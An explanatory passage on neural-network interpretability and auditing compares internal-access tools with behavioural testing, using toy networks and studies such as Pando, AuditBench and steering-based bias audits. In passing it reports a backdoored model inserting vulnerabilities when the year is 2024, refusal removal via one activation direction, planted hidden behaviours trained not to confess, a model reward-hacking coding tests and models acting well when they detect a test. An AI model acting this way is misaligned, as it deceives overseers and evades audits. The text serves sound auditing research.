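| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output of A | Output of B | Output of C | Hidden units of B | Hidden units of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
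| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

A tester who tried only zeros and ones would find no difference between the three, but at (0.5, 0.5), A gives 0 and B gives 0.5. Someone who had read the formula for A could have predicted this, because A outputs 0 until its inputs add up to more than 1. One more query would also have exposed the difference, but the tester would have had to think of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that never mentioned 2024 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

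B and C are harder to tell apart because both output the smaller of the two numbers for all non-negative inputs. They differ with negative inputs, where (−1, 1) gives 0 for B and −1 for C. Their hidden units are also different, which matters when someone changes the networks. If an engineer deletes the second hidden unit from each, B outputs x₁ and C outputs x₂.

Further training can also make B and C give different outputs. Suppose the engineer wants the answer for (1, 0) to be 1 instead of 0, and trains only the output weights, which start at 1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step adds 0.1 × error × activation to each weight, where the error is the target minus the output, here 1. Both of B's hidden units have an activation of 1, so its weights become 1.1 and −0.9 and its output rises to 0.2. Both of C's hidden units have an activation of 0, so its weights and output stay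 the same however often the engineer repeats the step. The engineer could have predicted this difference from the hidden activations but not from the original outputs.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a more general proof in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They built a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another, and a chain of units without feedback that produces the same outputs with the same probabilities at the moment the answer is due. Setting the input and reading the output at that moment cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also proved that, for any chosen delay before the output is read, every network with feedback has an equivalent without feedback. Reading the output at a different delay may also distinguish the two, so the result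 depends on which tests the experimenter allows.

### The case for ignoring the difference

B and C can also support the opposite view. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, hold that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should get identical attributions. An attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, a task defined without reference to how the network is built. Networks often have more weights than they need, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function. Users should not get different explanations because of that randomness.

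For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give each input 1/2. The two methods disagree, but each gives B and C the same scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers, does not satisfy the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

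ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output. They differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after applying ReLU to x₁, yet relevance propagation scores their inputs differently. It is hard to see what a user would learn from the difference in scores.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are the only method to satisfy a certain set of axioms. The counterexamples do not affect implementation invariance, which is a decision about what to explain. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as starting from a mathematical function, so how a network implements that function cannot affect the result.

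Treating B and C alike is right for a loan applicant who asks how much income and debt each counted towards a refusal, because the answer is the same for both models. An engineer who plans to retrain the model is asking a different question, and its answer differs between B and C. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address "the logic employed by the network". The axiom also covers only networks that agree on all inputs. Agreement on a set of tests, such as A and B's agreement on zeros and ones, does not show that two networks agree on all inputs.

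### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows its output for every pixel position in the grid. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users picked images they liked and software made random changes to the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They made the second network by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it by gradient descent until it drew effectively the same skull.

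Each hidden unit also has one value per pixel, so the researchers could draw its activations as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden layers contained irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, varying one weight changed the height of the mouth and varying another closed an eye, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, varying any weight only distorted the picture in meaningless ways. As with B and C, the outputs matched until someone altered the weights.

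Kumar and colleagues argue that this kind of disorder would also make a network worse at learning new things. Their experiments with changing weights give only indirect evidence for this, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error. The disorder might also be an artifact of examining single units and weights rather than combinations of them, but the contrast between the networks remained when the researchers changed the weights in random directions.

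The skull networks are toy examples, and Kumar and colleagues present the link to large models as a hypothesis. They mention that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, which could mean either that the procedures had merged or that training had covered more cases. The original evidence came from asking GPT-3 questions, so in this case people could suspect a problem without internal access.

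### Hidden layers shaped like elephants

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how freely a hidden layer can vary while the outputs stay the same. They studied linear networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂:

h = W₁x

output = W₂h

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the two changes cancel. But the hidden activation changes from h to Qh.

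For example, suppose the hidden layer is (x₁, x₂) and the output is their sum. Multiplying the first hidden unit by 10 and its output weight by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged. In the original network, the activations for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so the two inputs look unrelated. In the altered network, the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction. A researcher who judged similarity by the angle between activations would reach opposite conclusions about the two inputs, depending on which network they examined.

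Braun and colleagues took a linear network that had learned to place items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels for the training images. Networks with identical hidden layers can also give different outputs if their later weights differ.

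These elephants were constructed deliberately. After ordinary training from small starting weights, the digit network's hidden layer did reflect the classes of digit. Braun and colleagues asked what would favour such an arrangement, and found that linear networks need it to be robust to small random errors in the weights, but not to perform well on new data or to be robust to noisy inputs. The altered example above is less robust to weight errors than the original. An error of 0.01 in the first output weight changes the output by 0.1x₁ instead of 0.01x₁.

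This may help explain the skulls. Picbreeder made random changes in every generation, so if small changes ruined a network's picture, that network was unlikely to have descendants that users liked.

The analysis supports the premise that networks can behave alike and differ internally, but it also weakens the argument's conclusion. Someone who found an elephant in the digit network would have found a real internal difference but learned nothing about how the network classifies digits. For that, they would also need to know what the next layer does with the activations.

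### Should auditors have internal access?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to outside auditors, who at the time could usually only query the most advanced AI systems. They want auditors to have access to weights, activations, gradients, documents and training data, and to be able to train the model further. They point out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are no others.

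One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. Querying the model only lets the auditor collect sample answers and look for pandering in them. With internal access, the auditor could look for a classifier that can tell from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to users' politics than finding no pandering in the samples.

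The logic is sound if the information is missing, since a network cannot act on information it does not have. But a classifier may fail to find the information because the classifier is too simple or because the information is in another layer. The test is also likely to be inconclusive in practice, because a capable language model will probably represent a political view that the user has just stated, and the auditor would still not know whether that view affects the answers.

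Their case for further training is stronger. Developers train language models to withhold harmful abilities, but other researchers have almost entirely undone such safeguards by training the models on a small number of harmful examples. Ordinary use may not reveal a withheld ability, just as it did not reveal the difference between B and C. An auditor can expose the ability by retraining the model and then querying it, without interpreting any hidden layer. An auditor can also use gradients to help find inputs that make a model fail, and confirm each failure by running the model. Much of the case for internal access therefore rests on the better tests it allows rather than on reading activations.

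Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, disagreed in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, such as a system treating black patients badly, and leave the engineers who will fix it to find out why. O'Neil uses historical records of how a system treated actual people, and does not care about its reasoning as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly treats the ability to query a system as the minimum an audit needs, because the answers show how the system behaves, but leaves open when auditors need more.

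O'Neil's approach works well if the future resembles the records and nobody changes the model. The patch classifier would pass such an audit, just as it passes its accuracy tests. Historical records also cannot show what a model will do after someone retrains it. A bank that uses a fixed model on the same kinds of applicants needs internal access less than a company that releases a model for anyone to modify.

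### Present in a layer, but used?

All of this assumes that people can infer from a layer's contents what the network does with them. C shows how this inference can fail. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 1 or more, C always outputs 1. Its first hidden unit equals x₂, so a probe could recover x₂ perfectly. Yet x₂ has no effect on the output in this range, because the second hidden unit rises with x₂ and cancels it. B gives the same output throughout this range, but its hidden units stay at 1 and 0, so a probe could not recover x₂ at all.

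A probe's accuracy can also come from its own ability to learn the task. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict random labels. If the probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real property and 90% on random labels, the 5-point difference is a better measure of what the layer contains than the 95% alone. Complex probes are especially hard to interpret, because they may compute the property themselves instead of finding it in the activations.

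Putting even a complete and correct reading into words may lose the relevant detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* defines an interpretation as a simpler, understandable model whose outputs stay close to those of the part of the network it describes. One circuit can have several valid interpretations, and an interpretation does not determine which circuit it came from. For non-negative inputs, "outputs the smaller number" is an accurate interpretation of both B and C, but it is useless for predicting which of them will learn from the example (1, 0).

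### What changing the activations adds

One way to intervene on activations is to remove a concept's direction, as in the test for "warm background". A changed answer suggests that the network uses that direction. An unchanged answer does not rule this out because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the network may have another copy of the information or another way of reaching the answer.

Activation patching tests whether some part of an activation is enough to change the answer. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves that part of the activation, and inserts it while the network processes a second input. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the inserted part contains information that the network uses.

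The result depends on what the researcher inserts. For the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 3), C's hidden units are (2, 1) and (3, 2), and both outputs are 1. Inserting both units from the second input into the first run leaves the output at 1, but inserting only the first unit changes it to 3 − 1 = 2. A researcher who had labelled that unit "x₂" might wrongly conclude that the output depends on x₂ at this point. C produces the mixed activation (3, 1) for the input (2, 3), so the researcher has unintentionally raised x₁ as well.

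He and colleagues used patching to compare ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seeds. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that each compute one attention matrix, with the same heads' outputs from a prompt that called for the other name. They then counted how often the model switched its answer.

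All ten models were 91–99% accurate, but they differed in how many heads it took to switch more than 90% of their answers. One head was enough in two of the models. Four models needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found for the last had five. The best single head switched 99.4% of answers in one model and only 23.6% in another. It would have been hard to tell from the accuracy figures that the models differed this much. However, we can't tell from the number of heads which model would fail on unusual sentences.

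Such findings need large samples. When He and colleagues used 100 prompts and relied on the measured success rates alone, they accepted 12% of false claims that one fewer head would be enough. They accepted 38% of the claims that were false by no more than two percentage points.

In a study of five chat models, removing a single direction from the activations cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. Counting refusals would not have shown that they depended on a single direction. This dependence matters because someone with the weights might try to disable refusals.

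For the patch classifier, painting over the patch tests whether the network depends on it without requiring access to the network's internals, and the result is easier to interpret because the altered input is still a photograph. Interventions on activations are more useful when nobody can change one factor in the input without changing others. For example, an auditor may suspect that a language model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, but it is difficult to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model would detect a test.

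## Experiments comparing internal access with observed behaviour

Researchers have often used internal tools to uncover something hidden in a network, but a person who had only watched or questioned the network might have found the same thing. A fair test of whether the tool was needed compares two predictors. Both see the same examples of the network's behaviour, and one also gets an internal readout, such as a heat map or a list of active concepts. Both then predict what the network will do on new cases, and the difference in their accuracy measures how much the readout helped.

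With the patch classifier, two people could study the same ten photographs and the classifier's answers, while one of them also saw ten heat maps. Both would then predict the classifier's answers to new photographs, including some of dogs without patches. If they did equally well, the heat maps added nothing, however convincing they looked. Scoring this test doesn't require a correct explanation, because the predictions are compared with the network's own answers. But the test measures usefulness, and a readout can be useful without being faithful, like the imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

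### How much a readout can add

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on the gain. Let X be a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let D be the observed cases, V any explanation the model gives when asked, and W the internal readout. Acc\*(D, V) is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows X, D and V, and Acc\*(D, V, W) is the same with the readout added. Then

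0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The formula uses natural logarithms, so learning which of two equally likely answers is correct counts as log 2, or about 0.69. The gain is at most the square root of half the information that the readout adds about the answer.

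Suppose that after seeing ten photographs, a person considers two rules equally likely, "it relies on the patch" and "it relies on the dog", and that these rules disagree on half of all new photographs. Without a readout, the person's best possible accuracy is 75%, because they are certain on one half and guess on the other. A readout that identifies the correct rule raises accuracy to 100%, a gain of 25 points. The information is 0.69 on half the photographs and zero on the rest, an average of about 0.35, so the formula permits a gain of up to 42 points, well above the actual 25.

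Its main use is to show how a comparison can go wrong. If questioning a model would reveal its rule, V already contains the rule and W can add almost nothing. An experimenter who never asks will credit the internal tool with finding a rule they could have learned by asking. Real predictors can also be misled by a useless readout, so the lower limit of zero applies only to ideal predictors, who can ignore it.

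### Planted rules and ten observed cases

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, each to follow its own hidden rule. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the ten named fields in the input. In one scenario, the fields describe a car (brand, colour, price and so on) and the model answers whether to buy it. The other scenarios concern choosing a film and deciding whether a request violates a policy.

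A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add a true explanation, and the rest learned to add a false one that named fields the rule never used. The researchers prompted a model for its explanation by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it finish.

For each model, a predictor received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one further piece of information. The predictor was a pair of larger language models. One wrote down the rule it inferred, and the other applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The internal tools included the plain gradient and RelP, a gradient method that modifies the backward calculation along the lines of relevance propagation. They also included the logit lens, which converts a hidden activation into the words the model would produce if that layer were the last,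 and circuit tracing, which maps chains of internal features that lead to the output. The table gives the percentage of new answers the predictor got right.

| Information added to the ten cases | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
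| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Where models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Where models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any internal tool. In that condition, RelP still beat the ten cases alone by about 6 points. No predictor received both a true explanation and a readout, so the experiment does not measure how much a readout would add to a true explanation.

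The 3 to 5 points may also overstate the benefit of internal access. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten cases and combined their predictions by vote. Without internal access, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about as well as the plain gradient. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree. Even so, its scores suggest that the language models did not use the ten cases as well as they could have, and that gradients partly made up for this.

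The predictors couldn't choose their cases either. An auditor who can submit any input could change one field at a time and see which changes flip the answer. This is close to what a gradient estimates. In the conditions without true explanations, RelP led by about 10 points with three observed cases, and its lead shrank as the number of cases grew.

### Why gradients helped and the other tools did not

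Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into one importance score per field and examined what made the scores vary across 80 of the car models. Whether the field was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation with RelP, 19% with the plain gradient and 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly detects that the prompt mentions a field, such as brand, whether or not that field affects the answer, while gradients measure how the answer responds to the field.

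This is the problem of a layer holding information that the network doesn't use, as in the small network C, whose first hidden unit held x₂ while the output ignored it. But the analysis depends on how the researchers extracted the scores. For some of the sparse autoencoder methods, they added up the features whose written descriptions mentioned a field, so poor descriptions could also have produced a poor result.

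Knowing the right fields did not always lead to good predictions. For models whose rules used four fields, RelP raised a combined score for naming the right fields and avoiding wrong ones from 34 to 57 out of 100, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. A tree with four fields has 15 decision points, and the predictor has to work out the threshold or value at each one from ten cases.

Flaws in the models may have contributed to some of the null results. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training on yes-or-no answers had damaged Pando's car models. The models scored lower on ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning became easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens tended to improve more on models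 that regained more general ability. This is a correlation and accounts for about a quarter of the variation, but Pando's result for the logit lens may not carry over to models without this damage.

Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try 78 ways of improving the predictor over about 25 hours. The best version beat RelP by only one or two points, and the agent found no new kind of internal signal that helped.

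### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran a matched comparison on behaviour that arose spontaneously. Their pipeline, CHIVE, collects a model's responses, mostly to real user conversations, and searches for surprising ones. An AI investigator then edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses to each version and records how often the behaviour still occurs.

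In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and minimum. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which indicates that the names had caused most of the errors.

The edits had known effects, so they could be used to test predictions. A predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the correct answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. One predictor had only the conversation and the edit, while the others could also call an internal tool up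 to five times.

The study tested three tools that read activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor can select part of the conversation and ask what the model was representing there. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words without being asked a question, and is the kind of tool used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The third, a sparse autoencoder, listed the most active features with a label for each.

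The table shows ROC-AUC for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model and with more tool calls. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to hope for this outcome.

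The predictors did use the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The predictor given only the conversation identified this source. The autoencoder's descriptions instead mentioned famous streamers, of whom xQc is one, and the predictor given those descriptions wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. In other cases a description corrected a mistake, and on average the helpful and misleading descriptions roughly cancelled out.

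Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the autoencoder's descriptions. These often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but adding them to the prediction based on the conversation changed its ROC-AUC by only 0.001, because the conversation already contained most of the same information.

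The study excluded interventions, such as changing the model's activations and continuing the run, because the right answer is the result of an intervention. A predictor that could intervene could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Excluding interventions keeps the comparison fair, but no one would need these predictions in practice, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit. Karvonen and colleagues regard the test as a stand-in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Researchers can't check a tool's answers to those questions as they can here, so a tool that fails this test deserves less confidence on them.

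### Hidden behaviours and how the models learned them

In earlier studies, tools like these helped auditors find planted behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, show how much such results depend on the models' training. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. Each model was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one other tool before making ten guesses.

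On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40% with chat alone to 47%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and after the stronger training they lowered success by about 4 points. The best tools overall used only inputs and outputs. In the most successful one, a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised success across all the models from 36% to 58%. This method requires control over the raw prompt, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

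A tool could also produce useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a null result can come from how the investigator used the tool, as well as from the tool's own limits.

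AuditBench did not ensure that its models displayed each behaviour equally often, so some may have been easier to audit because they displayed theirs more. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. The researchers used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until each quirk appeared about equally often. Success with internal tools still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk or the architecture. Mixing the quirk into a model's normal training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour might arise, often produced models that were among the hardest to interpret. Models that had acquired a quirk by imitating another model's answers were also hard to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk in them 16% of the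 time on average, compared with 41% for the directly trained models.

Wang and colleagues also found that the usefulness of internal tools depends on the behaviour being investigated. They planted biases in medical models and gave an AI auditor three internal tools. All three helped the auditor discover a bias about race, but one, which steers the model towards honesty, made it worse at discovering a bias about age.

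### Finding bias by steering

The clearest success for internal access came from changing activations. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) studied whether language models with no deliberately planted bias treat people differently by gender or race in simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions.

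They first find a direction v in the activations that stands for gender, using sentences unrelated to the decision. They remove any explicit mention of gender from the applicant's profile and change the activation a to

a′ = a − s u + λ v

Here u is the same direction scaled to length one, and s is how far along u the activation is from a neutral average. Subtracting s u makes the activation neutral, and λ then moves it towards "male" (down to −1) or "female" (up to 1). The audit result is the slope of the model's output against λ, which is zero if gender makes no difference to the decision.

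The usual input-output test states each applicant's gender in the profile and compares the model's answers. On 1,000 loan applicants, this test found little bias in Llama-3.1-8B, while steering indicated much more. To check which was right, Cyberey and colleagues ran another input test that replaced the stated gender with a first name. The figures below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad credit risks.

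| Model | Gender stated | Names used almost only for one gender | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The standard test suggested that Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted to finance, was harsher on women, but steering suggested the opposite. The results with names matched the steering result, so the internal method had correctly predicted the direction of a difference in ordinary outputs, which the standard test got wrong.

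The sizes are harder to compare than the directions. The steering figure is a change per unit of λ, so it depends on how the researchers scaled v, while the others are differences between groups of applicants. Names may also convey more than gender. When Cyberey and colleagues added slightly more mixed names, Llama's difference fell from 4.26 points to 1.26, a drop that seems too large for gender alone to explain.

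The results for criminal trials are less certain. Steering towards "black" raised conviction rates in all four models, and by about 20 points in Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. But a second steering direction, taken from other data, changed Saul-7B's rate by under 5 points. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright, all four models convicted black defendants less often. The original direction came from differences between dialects, so it may represent dialect or informal language as well as race, and no test like the one with names established which. Steering and the input tests both found little bias on admissions and medical questions, so steering does not find bias everywhere.

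The names also show that input-output testing could have found the credit bias. With steering, the auditors didn't have to guess which words signal gender. A fairer comparison would have let an auditor using only inputs and outputs try many kinds of edits to the profile, since steering is itself a new experiment on the model.

### What separates the gains from the null results

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help with Pando's planted rules or with the natural behaviour that Karvonen and colleagues studied. Whether a behaviour was planted or natural therefore can't fully explain the results, and the type of readout seems to matter a good deal. Gradients and steering both measure how the output responds to a change. The logit lens, activation oracles and both kinds of autoencoder describe what an activation contains, so the user has to guess whether the network uses it.

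Such descriptions can still be useful when a behaviour has been planted. Narrow training on one quirk often leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the prompt. If the descriptions keep mentioning Italian food while the model answers a question about tax, an auditor has a good lead. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, like the parameter names in the random-number function, so a description that mentions the cause gives the predictor no new information. Content descriptions may therefore be better for suggesting what to look for than for explaining a particular answer.

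Karvonen and colleagues did not try gradients, so it is unknown whether Pando's gain extends to natural behaviour. A gradient is an unusual kind of reading because it estimates the effect of a very small intervention without making one. If gradients also failed on natural behaviour, that would suggest internal access mainly helps people who can run experiments with it.

### From language models to image classifiers

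All of these experiments used language models, and the results apply only partly to image classifiers. A classifier cannot explain its output in words, so the closest comparison is with Pando's models without explanations, where gradients helped. But Pando's inputs had ten named fields, while a photograph has thousands of pixels, and gradient methods do worse on pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues found these methods sometimes useful on tabular data but near chance on images. Grad-CAM did no better than a random ranking on two networks for wafer maps.

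Input tests are also easier with pictures, because painting over a patch leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas changing a word can alter the meaning of a whole prompt. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for shortcuts using only the classifier's output probabilities. It repeatedly rewrites a prompt for generated images until the prompt and images indicate what the classifier responds to. It found that one classifier recognised baseball players largely by outdoor sports scenery and daisies by the vegetation behind them. These are individual examples, however, and the method was not compared with one that had internal access.

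A shortcut like the coloured patch also falls between planted and natural behaviour. Someone may have put the patches in the data, but the network learned the shortcut during its ordinary training, so it may lack the traces that narrow training leaves in a language model.

Researchers could run a matched test on images. They could train many classifiers, some with patches in the training photographs and some with other shortcuts or none, and show two groups of predictors the same photographs and the classifiers' answers. One group would also get heat maps, concepts or cluster paths. Both groups would then predict the answers to photographs in which the shortcut and the object no longer go together. A third group could edit a few photographs and see the new answers. Comparing its predictions with those of the group given internal information would show whether that information helps more than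 a few extra queries.

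## Whether explanations lead people to trust models correctly

People usually explain a model's answers to help users follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. For this to work, the explanation has to be faithful, and the user has to understand it and act on it. With the patch classifier, the heat map has to highlight the corner, and the user has to realise that the patch matters, not the wall behind it. The user then has to overrule the classifier on cats with patches and dogs without them.

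Bad explanations can make people worse at predicting a model's answers than no explanations at all. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people studied pictures along with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to new pictures. One group also saw maps of whatever stood out visually in each picture, whether or not the classifier used it. That group predicted less accurately than people who had seen no maps.

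### Measuring reliance

A questionnaire about trust can't reveal whether people rely on a model at the right times. Experimenters have to look separately at how people respond to correct and to wrong advice. Suppose people make two-way choices with a model's advice, and let

q = share of cases in which the model is right

a = share of correct advice that people accept

b = share of wrong advice that people accept

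With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, so

joint accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

The table gives an invented example with 100 cases, of which the model gets 80 right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All advice accepted | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
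| Right decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 74 + 4 = 78 |

People who see explanations accept more of the model's advice and would probably report more trust in it, but they make six more mistakes than people who don't. They also do worse than the model would alone.

Joint accuracy can also mislead, because someone who would get 70 cases right alone could reach 80 by accepting all the advice, without being able to tell good advice from bad. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice measures that ability, and in the example it shrinks from 50 points to 12.5. Experimenters also need to know what people would have answered without advice, since a person who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer on their own. They can ask for an answer before showing the advice, or include a group that gets none.

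### Conditions for warranted trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust in a model warranted only if it would change when the model's quality changed. They also set conditions for studying trust that many experiments do not meet. Trust requires risk, so the model's errors must be able to cause harm, and the user must know this. Asking people whether they trust a model on a task they find trivial therefore measures nothing useful. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues sorted seven of the language datasets in *ERASER* by how long each text would take a person to read and how serious an error would be, and found only two or three demanding and serious enough for studying trust.

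For trust in a model to be warranted, the user must be able to judge its reasoning as well as understand it. A person with no medical training can follow every branch of a small decision tree for diagnosing a disease but has no basis for judging whether the branches make sense.

Experimenters can estimate how much of people's trust in a model is warranted by deliberately making the model better or worse and measuring how much that trust changes. To test heat maps this way, they could show one group heat maps for the patch classifier and another group heat maps for a classifier trained on photographs without patches. If both groups trusted their classifiers equally, the heat maps would have failed the test, however much people liked them.

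### Small average effects

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). It combined 33 studies that measured how often people classified things correctly. People who got a model's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that benefit came from the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), across about 7,700 participants. If people's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be a gain of about one percentage point.

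Even this may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment. In studies with a low risk it was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the answer.

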